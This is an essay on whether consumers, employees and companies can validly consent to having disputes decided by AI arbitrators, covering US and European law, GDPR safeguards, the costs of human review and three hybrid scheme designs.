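A right to a human hearing exists for the parties' benefit, and people can usually give up rights of that kind. They do so whenever they settle a claim or agree to arbitrate on documents alone. If a consumer and a trader would both rather have an answer from software tomorrow than from a person in three months, a lawmaker needs a good reason to stop them.

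### The argument from consent

Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration*, argue that the law should let parties choose to do without a human arbitrator. They regard arbitration as private self-government whose authority comes from contract. Parties can already pick a specialist as arbitrator, skip the hearing or keep the whole case secret, and American courts enforce such choices under the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA). Broyde and Mei quote Judge Richard Posner's remark that parties can stipulate "whatever procedures they want", short of trial by battle or ordeal or, "more doubtfully", a panel of three monkeys. They think an AI arbitrator is well within those limits.

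Broyde and Mei also argue that AI can meet the standard of fairness in arbitration, which is lower than in court. The losing party must have had notice and a chance to take part, and software can provide both. Courts overturn awards for misconduct, but Broyde and Mei think an AI system cannot commit it. They accept that AI can be biased, but blame the human data it learns from and see the bias as a reason to improve the technology. They don't expect a human reviewer to help much. They cite an experiment on spotting fake reviews in which AI alone was right 86.3 per cent of the time, people alone 54.6 per cent, and people with AI 74 per cent.

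AI would also make arbitration cheaper, and the current cost keeps some people from bringing claims. Parties may care more about cost, speed or consistency than about having a person decide, so Broyde and Mei think the parties should set their own standard of fairness. They argue that outsiders have no grounds to forbid informed adults from choosing AI. Arbitration would then be a way to test which disputes suit software and which suit people.

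Some of the supporting evidence is weak. The fake review experiment used online workers who did little better than guessing, so it is a poor guide to what a trained arbitrator would add. The claim about misconduct is also hasty. Refusing to hear relevant evidence is a form of misconduct, and a system that skips the second page of a repair report does the same harm to the losing party. Evans (2026) points out in *The Silicon Arbiter* that the FAA's grounds for overturning an award, such as corruption and partiality, presuppose a human wrongdoer. A party who agrees to an AI arbitrator may therefore also lose protection against a bad award.

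But the main argument doesn't depend on AI being better than a person, because two people may sensibly prefer a quick answer to the best possible one. It holds only if both know what they are choosing and can refuse, and Broyde and Mei themselves add that the arbitration clause must be free of one-sided terms.

### Agreeing to a decision and enforcing it

Two people can let software settle their dispute if both then do what it says. But if the loser refuses to pay, a court may not enforce the decision. Evans argues that under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, courts can enforce an award only if a human made it. Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can't Issue Confirmable Awards* reaches the same conclusion, partly because dictionaries from that time define an arbitrator as a person. On this view, the parties' consent doesn't help, because they cannot change a statute by contract.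 Szalai, however, concludes in *Stranger Disputes* from the Act's history, values and text that it would support an AI arbitrator.

Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, agrees that the FAA covers only decisions by a "person", but would let each state decide whether to enforce agreements to use AI. Horton admits that this approach might at first amount to a nationwide ban, because roughly twenty states define an arbitrator by statute as "an individual".

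England, Scotland and France all require an arbitrator to be a natural person, according to Horton. In Scotland this is a mandatory rule of the *Arbitration (Scotland) Act 2010*, which the parties cannot change or exclude by agreement. Two companies in Edinburgh therefore can't obtain an arbitral award from software, however well they understand it. Japan has no express rule, but Kosada Law notes that its provisions on an arbitrator's resignation and death presuppose a human. Walters, in *Robots replacing human arbitrators*, compared the laws of eleven jurisdictions and found that none clearly provides for a robot arbitrator.

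These rules may most obstruct the small claims for which AI would be most useful. An agreement to follow a program's decision can still be a binding contract, as Evans accepts, so the winner could sue the loser for breaking it. A company owed €50,000 might sue, but a consumer owed €600 probably wouldn't. The rules matter less where someone already holds the money. An online marketplace that has not yet passed on the buyer's payment can carry out a decision without going to court.

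### Two companies, a consumer and an employee

Suppose two wholesalers, each with its own lawyers, expect 200 small disputes a year over damaged deliveries. They could test an AI system on fifty old disputes to see how often it goes wrong, then agree to let it decide new claims of up to €5,000 without a human. If its errors favour neither side, they will partly cancel out over 200 cases. Horton sees no clear reason why the law should stop two equally powerful parties from agreeing to this. But companies aren't always equally powerful. A small subcontractor that depends on a main contractor for next year's work may have little choice about accepting such a clause.

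The consumer with the €600 laptop probably never read the trader's terms. The Systemic Justice Project's *Clauses and Consent* cites a 2015 American study in which fewer than 9 per cent of consumers realised both that a contract contained an arbitration clause and that the clause would keep them out of court. People who miss this are unlikely to notice that the arbitrator is a computer program.

Horton (2025) examined 582 arbitration clauses that Fortune 500 companies imposed on customers or workers. About half contained a term that may be unfair enough for a court to strike down. Broyde and Mei's condition would therefore exclude a large share of the contracts in which American companies might introduce AI arbitration.

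Courts enforce plenty of other terms that nobody reads, but overlooking an arbitration clause is more serious than overlooking a delivery charge of a few euros, because the consumer may lose the means of enforcing the rest of the contract. EU law already treats such clauses differently. Under the 2013 directive on consumer ADR, an agreement made before the dispute does not bind the consumer if it takes away the right to go to court. An imposed solution binds the parties only if they knew in advance that it would be binding and specifically accepted this. Evans would also require specific consent to AI, which a standard-form clause could not supply.

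An employee may understand the clause and sign it anyway, because refusing could mean losing the job. Asking for consent again after a dispute begins helps employees less than consumers, because an employee who still works there has reasons to avoid annoying the employer. Horton cites research in which lawyers took on 19 per cent of potential clients who were free to sue their employer, but only 11 per cent of those who had to arbitrate. In another study, employees' chances of winning fell each time the same employer returned to arbitration.

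An AI arbitrator would not favor the employer in the hope of being hired again, which removes one possible cause of that pattern. But an employer that used the system repeatedly would still have the advantage of knowing how it tends to respond. Evans suggests that legislators might reserve discrimination claims for humans.

Even a change that seems purely practical can alter who wins. Public Citizen's *Horton article finds plaintiffs less likely to win in forced remote arbitration* reports that plaintiffs won less often in the video hearings that spread during the pandemic. Those cases may have differed from earlier ones in other ways, but an institution that introduces AI should still publish how often each side wins before and after the change.

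### How far consent goes under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR protects only natural persons, so it does not restrict the two wholesalers. The exception for explicit consent applies to the consumer only if the consent is specific, informed and freely given. Ticking a box to accept the trader's general terms would not meet that standard. European data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually consent freely to what an employer proposes.

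Valid consent lets the software decide first, but the consumer keeps the right to obtain human intervention, contest the decision and receive an explanation. Article 22 contains no procedure for waiving these safeguards. A consumer can choose never to ask for human intervention, but an institution cannot make that choice a condition of using its service. The consumer can withdraw consent at any time, although this doesn't make the earlier processing unlawful.

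An individual in the EU can therefore agree to an AI decision with review on request, but not to a significant decision with no right to human review. The parties also can't waive the oversight duties in the AI Act, because those duties fall on the provider and the deployer. This limit on freedom of contract is fairly mild, because the consumer can still take the quick answer and the limit adds no work for the institution when the consumer is satisfied.

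### What a person costs in a €600 dispute

If a qualified reviewer costs €150 an hour and spends two hours on the laptop file, the review costs

2 × €150 = €300

Two hours of human review at €150 an hour would cost €300, half the value of a €600 claim. If review could cost no more than a tenth of the claim, it would have to take 24 minutes or less. For a €6,000 claim, the same two hours would cost 5 per cent of the claim.

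The expected benefit of routine review is smaller still. Suppose the system decides 5 per cent of such claims wrongly, and reviewers correct 80 per cent of those errors without introducing any of their own. The review then changes the outcome in 4 per cent of cases, and the average amount it moves to the right party is

€600 × 0.05 × 0.80 = €24

The office would be spending €300 to get €24 to the party entitled to it. At these rates, the claim would have to be worth €7,500 before the review paid for itself in money. The figures are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the parties' trust in the procedure and the value of discovering a fault that affects other cases. It is still a strong reason not to require two hours of human review in every small dispute.

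The consumer wouldn't necessarily save €300, because EU law prefers consumer ADR to be free or nearly free for the consumer, and the trader, the scheme or the taxpayer usually bears the cost. Broyde and Mei wrongly count the company's costs as the consumer's when they estimate that AI could save an American consumer about $4,625. They add a filing fee of $225, a case management fee of $1,400, a hearing fee of $500 and $2,500 for a day of the arbitrator's time. But they also say that businesses pay the hearing fee, and Horton notes that companies typically pay the arbitrator. Most of the saving would go to the company, and an institution would presumably charge something for the software.

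Companies have another reason to want cheap decisions. In recent years, American lawyers have filed thousands of individual arbitrations at once against a single company, which can then owe millions of dollars in fees. Horton expects AI to relieve companies of that burden. AI could also get every claimant a decision, but claimants would lose a means of pressing the company to settle.

### Machines for the poor

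Many people would find it unjust if those with large claims got a human arbitrator while those with small claims got a machine. The injustice is greater than it looks from the sums alone, because an amount like €600 may be a minor annoyance to one household but a month's food for another. A cheap automated tier could also weaken the political case for funding a human one. Governments that can point to an AI service for small claims may let the waiting list for a tribunal grow.

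The usual reply is that people with small claims mostly don't get a human now. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little or no legal help for 92 per cent of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them. That figure covers problems such as debt and housing, and is weak evidence of how many people would use an AI arbitrator. Horton quotes the legal scholar Judith Resnik's conclusion that, mass filings aside, "almost no consumers or employees 'do' arbitration at all".

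Some people drop valid claims for reasons other than cost. Arnone and Giacalone (2026), in *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution*, describe people who have lost cryptocurrency and give up because they cannot follow the legal terms or the transaction records. Software that explains a claim in plain language could help them even if a person makes the decision. Abbott and Elliott write that some people find it easier to confide in an AI system than in a human neutral. But if people stay away because they distrust arbitration, replacing the arbitrator with software could discourage them further, and Horton expects the change to deter some claimants.

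Offering an AI procedure to people who have no realistic alternative is much easier to defend than taking away a human decision they could have had. A consumer loses that decision when a company's terms replace a small claims court or a free ombudsman with an AI procedure. The test should be what the party could have used without the AI system.

### Three compromises

A scheme could let AI decide and allow either party to appeal to a person. It could provide a human by default and let both parties opt out once the dispute has arisen. Or the AI could propose an outcome that becomes binding only if both parties accept it. The table compares the cost of human time under each option for 10,000 claims of €600 each, at €300 for each case that reaches a person. The figures are based on a party appealing in 10 per cent of cases, both parties opting out in 50 per cent, and both accepting the AI's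 proposal in 60 per cent.

| Design | What it protects | Cost of human time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decision with appeal to a person | A quick result for everyone and a human hearing for those who ask | €300,000 | People with wrong decisions may not appeal |
| Human by default, with an agreed opt-out | The choice of a human, even for people who do nothing | €1,500,000 | Slow and expensive; a scheme may push people to opt out |
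| AI proposal that binds only if both accept | Each party's power to refuse | €1,200,000 if a person decides the rest | Without a human to decide the rest, 4,000 claims stay unresolved |

The first design comes closest to what the GDPR already allows with consent. Its weakness is that few people request a review when they have to ask for one. A free appeal would help, but it would also let a trader delay every payment by appealing, so the scheme might charge traders for appeals they lose. Where the law requires a human arbitrator, the AI decision could not count as an award, and the scheme would need another way to make it binding.

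How freely parties choose to do without a human depends on how practical it is to get a human decision. If a human decision takes nine months and an AI decision takes a day, most people will choose the AI whatever they think of it. The AAA's system is only a partial model for letting parties do without a human, because a human signs the award whichever procedure they choose.

An AI proposal avoids most of the legal difficulty because neither party has to accept it. It suits disputes with several possible solutions, such as a repair, a replacement or part of the money. If the trader rejects the proposal, it does little for the consumer unless a person then decides the dispute. A scheme could make the proposal binding on the trader once the consumer accepts it, as some ombudsmen's decisions are, but the trader would then have the same claim to a human hearing as any other party facing an imposed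 result.

The AI decision with a free appeal seems the best of these designs for the €600 laptop, provided the consumer agrees to it after the dispute begins and pays nothing until any appeal is over. An employee with a discrimination claim should have a human by default, because the stakes are higher and consent is less reliable. The two wholesalers could reasonably do without a person altogether, if the law where they arbitrate allows it.
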